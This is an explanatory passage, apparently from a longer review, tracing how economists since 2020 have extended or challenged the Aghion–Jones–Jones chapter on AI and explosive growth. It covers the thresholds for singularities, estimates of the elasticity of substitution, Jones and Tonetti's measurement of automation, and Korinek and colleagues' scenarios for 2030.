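Trammell also objected that the chapter takes the automation of research as given, although technological progress presumably drives it. He reported that, for some parameter values, growth explodes when the model includes this link. He also complained that the chapter emphasizes obstacles at the end. Its discussion of singularities ends with bottlenecks, and its conclusion introduces explosive growth as a "(theoretical) possibility". He describes the emphasis fairly, though hard-to-improve tasks are also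 the chapter's main theme.

In *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Benzell (2023) gave the chapter 80 out of 100. He called its classification of singularities the best he had seen, but wanted a small table of existing estimates for the main parameters. He objected mainly to the constant saving rate, which he said neither of the usual models of saving supports. As an example of what this assumption leaves out, he cited Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, where society has highly productive robots but stays poor because it reinvests so little.

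The saving rate does not appear in γ, so in Example 3 a low but constant rate only delays the explosion. A rate that kept falling as capital accumulated could prevent it. If the saving rate fell in proportion to K^(−0.1), the effect would be the same as lowering α by 0.1 in the equation for capital. With φ = −2 and 90% of research automated, an explosion would then require machines to do more than 80% of goods tasks, instead of more than 70%.

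In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Aghion, Jones and Jones thanked both reviewers for "many excellent points" and said they agreed with them all.

### More systematic conditions

Trammell had already begun a broader review with the economist Anton Korinek. They first issued it as a working paper in October 2020, revised it several times, and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They analyze the automation of goods production, research, and both together under different elasticities, and call Example 3 the "Cobb-Douglas edge case".

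Their review gives a short derivation of the threshold, which assumes that capital stays in proportion to output. When σ is 1, capital is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the equation for ideas makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to A raised to the power β/(1−α) − (1−φ). This exponent is positive exactly when γ is above 1.

Trammell and Korinek also consider how well research can run in parallel. Doubling the number of machine researchers may not double the rate of discovery, since some will duplicate each other's work, so the power on capital may be below 1 even when machines do all the research. If it is 0.6, doubling the machines speeds up discovery by only about 52%. With α = 1/3 and φ = 0, γ is then 0.9, and full automation of research alone is not enough.

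If some experiments have to be done in sequence, technological progress may have a maximum rate, however many machines do research. Full automation of both sides would then give only a Type I explosion. The main result that Trammell proposed in his evaluation therefore holds only if more research effort can always speed up progress.

Natural resources do not necessarily prevent an explosion. If they keep a fixed 5% of income, α can rise only to 0.95, but with φ = −2, γ is still above 1 as long as β is above 0.15. If resources are instead essential, with an elasticity of substitution below one, growth may eventually slow even under full automation, though Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first.

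Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add a reason why both automated shares would rise together. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. A single index, growing at a fixed rate much as computing power has, marks the most complex task that machines can do. As it rises, machines take over more tasks in both goods production and research, though not necessarily at the same pace. Output becomes infinite at a finite date once the index is high enough that the automated share of research, divided by (1−α)(1−φ), exceeds 1. This is the chapter's condition with σ = 1, and a forecast of the index also gives the date when it is met.

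The value of an extra hour of work in goods production also becomes infinite, because people still do some essential tasks. For this result, Korinek and Suh assume constant saving, a constant division of capital between goods and research, and no depreciation. They also set the elasticity to one, although it is below one in most of their paper. They expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually.

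Whether partial automation causes an explosion can depend on the elasticity. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year in both goods production and research, starting from none, and φ is −2. With an elasticity of one, γ passes 1 after about 139 years, when machines do 75% of the tasks, and an explosion follows. With an elasticity of one half, the same automation never produces an explosion, and growth settles at about 2.7% a year.

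## How both sides of the explosive-growth debate have used the chapter since 2020

Since 2020, people who expect explosive growth have mostly developed the chapter's account of the feedback between capital and ideas, while those who expect slower change have tried to measure how much the tasks still done by humans limit output.

### More loops between more kinds of research

Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a detailed case for explosive growth in a 2021 report, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against it in 2023. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, all three define explosive growth as about 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. This standard is looser than the chapter's, because steady 30% growth doesn't count as either of the chapter's two types of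 explosion.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chapter's single stock of ideas with a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

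A network of sectors can explode even when no sector would do so alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software leads, through automated software research, to a further 0.95% improvement. By itself, this loop would fade, as it would with a γ of 0.95. The loop in the rest of technology is much weaker, at 0.2. But a 1% improvement in software also improves other technology by 0.1%, and a 1% improvement in other technology improves software by 0.5%. The whole system then explodes, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05) is larger than the product of the two loops' shortfalls from 1 (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04).

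In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. This condition is demanding because, in the chapter's model, output has a ceiling when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one and the automated share is fixed. Machines therefore have to keep taking over the remaining human tasks.

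The research group Epoch AI has its own economic model, GATE. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70%. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an explosion is still probable, but the usual evidence for a rapid one is weaker if much research has to happen in sequence.

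### Measuring the weak links

Charles Jones has worked on the other side of the question with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) divides American productivity growth into three sources: machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so the least productive tasks limit output more than in most of the chapter's worked numbers above.

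Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate automation. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each was automated at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The pace was fairly stable, much as on the chapter's path of steady growth.

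Jones and Tonetti use this pace to work out how fast machines improved. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, and with an elasticity of 0.3 this effect alone should have raised labour's effective productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%, which leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks or to other sources. But total productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.2% a year, so that growth must have come from machines. Because machines account for only about 35% of costs, they must have improved at individual tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The gap is at least 3 points in all five industries they study.

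These gaps are minimum estimates, assuming firms tend to automate the tasks where labour costs most. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine has only just become as cheap as the worker. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider a scenario in which machines improved at their historical pace but took over no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

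This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the claim that automation drove growth loses most of its support. Changing the elasticity matters less. With an elasticity of 0.1, the gap is still 2.2 points and the lost growth is 57%. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to get margins of error, and they call their March 2026 draft preliminary. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) still put the gap at 5 points.

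They also work through an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP. If nothing else changes, so that the displaced workers stay idle, GDP rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by half at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at 0.3 would be about 48%.

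### Why one model gives both 2.5% growth and infinite income

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti let research determine the pace of automation, which the chapter had taken as given. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They set φ at −2. In their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but stays above it as long as output is finite.

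If machines improve at the pace of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

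The two runs fall on opposite sides of a threshold much like the chapter's. The counterpart of γ is

Φ = (θ_people + θ_machines × capital share/labour share) / (1−φ)

where each θ is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the stock of ideas improves people or machines at their tasks. In both runs θ_people is 0.5 and the capital share settles at about 36%, which makes the ratio of the shares 0.57. For private business, θ_machines is 4.13, so Φ is (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57)/3 = 0.95. For computers, θ_machines is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

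Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate that depends on population growth. That rate can still be high, reaching 19% a year if Φ is 0.95 and the population grows 1% a year. The private business run is approaching its constant rate very slowly.

A long-run capital share of 38% instead of 36% would lift Φ above 1 for private business, but crossing that threshold would change little in the coming decades. Jones and Tonetti find that even in a variant where machines eventually do every task and growth explodes, the economy's path is indistinguishable from the baseline for the next 75 years.

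The simulation's dates are unreliable because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Growth also explodes in the simulation only if machines can keep taking over tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

Still, the run changes one of the chapter's conclusions. Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth can explode with an elasticity below one only if machines do all the tasks. Jones and Tonetti get an explosion with an elasticity of 0.3, even though people still do some tasks at every date before the explosion, because automation speeds up as ideas accumulate. Trammell had reported something similar in his evaluation of the chapter.

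Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson and colleagues that weak links delay an explosion but that fast enough automation can overcome them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to weak links, but the pace of automation seems at least as important. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

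### What the three authors say now

Charles Jones, who has taken leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic, gives his current view in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026). He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, after 150 years in which American growth stayed near 2%, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he writes that machines must take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth accelerates. He adds that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, since someone could do great harm by using AI to break a single essential part of the economy, such as the financial system.

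Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. As a rough illustration, suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up half the cost of research in a field. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, and the other tasks had the same people and equipment as before, the field would progress only twice as fast.

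Aghion's later estimate covers a much shorter period. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti recount that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That would raise productivity by about 7% over ten years, which is a large gain by ordinary standards but far below explosive growth.

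### Growth of 15% by 2030

Charles Jones has also co-written a scenario with much faster growth. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Growth in 2030 is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. They attach no probabilities to these outcomes.

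In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work that people did in 2024, nine tenths of it without a worker, and makes each piece of that work more than twice as productive. No new tasks appear for people. GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

Faster research contributes almost nothing. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% higher than it would be without AI, partly because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anton Korinek and colleagues say that the model therefore cannot generate the chapter's singularities and that its estimate for research is probably too low. Korinek also co-wrote the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, mostly because of this feedback.

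On the day news outlets reported these scenarios, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas published a case against such fast growth, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is not far below the substantial scenario. They accept that growth theory allows an explosion and that AI's capabilities are already exploding, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

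They argue that double-digit growth needs several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of turning to services that depend on human contact or goods that need scarce materials. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy too much value, and AI has to make technology grow explosively by automating research.

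The extreme scenario shows that a short burst of growth doesn't require the last of these, because it can come from moving existing work to machines very quickly. Sustaining that growth is harder. Korinek and colleagues report growth of 15.4% in logarithms, which is an ordinary annual rate of 16.6%. Moll and Imas point out that an economy growing at that rate becomes ten times richer in 15 years.

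Automating cognitive work alone could hardly support that. In the Anthropic model, even if AI did all of it at no cost, every displaced worker found another job and capital were unlimited, output could not exceed about 12 times its level without AI. Fifteen years of such growth would take output most of the way to that limit, so machines would soon have to take over physical work too. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

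Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. A year like the one in the extreme scenario would probably lose them the bet.

The main assumptions compare as follows.

| Simulation | Elasticity between tasks | Remaining human tasks automated per year | φ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | 1.7% at first | −2 | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
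| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | about 4% at first | −2 | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | about 8.6%, from mid-2026 to 2030 | −2.1 | 15.4% growth in 2030 |

The value of φ is almost the same in all three, and it has little time to matter before 2030 anyway. The higher elasticity helps the extreme scenario, but the pace of automation differs most: it is about five times the historical pace and twice that of the computer industry. (The comparison is rough, since Korinek and colleagues weight tasks by pay and Jones and Tonetti count them equally.)

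### Evidence on the elasticity and the pace of automation

Most of the evidence on the elasticity between tasks is indirect, because economists usually estimate how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that favours 0.3 and newer studies that find between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, since the estimates also reflect firms shifting more tasks to machines when wages rise.

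Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power increased enormously. This also suggests that the elasticity of substitution is not above one, because the share should then have risen.

Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. The evidence favours a value below one, but it comes from earlier kinds of automation and is too imprecise to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. In the example of infinitely productive cognitive work, the gain is less than 20% at 0.3 and about 160% at 0.7.

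AI still does little of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 it could affect about 14% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it about a tenth of the time on those tasks, or for 1.4% of all work. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities improve and spread.

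AI research may be further along. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote in May 2026 that an AI model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models short of the frontier, though Clark did not expect this to happen in 2026. Frontier models may be harder, because they cost much more and depend on the work of many people. Clark bases this forecast mainly on published papers and the products AI companies have released.

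Strong bottlenecks could remain even if automation doubled the pace of AI research, as in the illustration of Benjamin Jones's argument. But if machines take over AI research much faster than other work, the economy will become more like the case Davidson and colleagues simulated, in which software research is fully automated and there is only 5% automation elsewhere.
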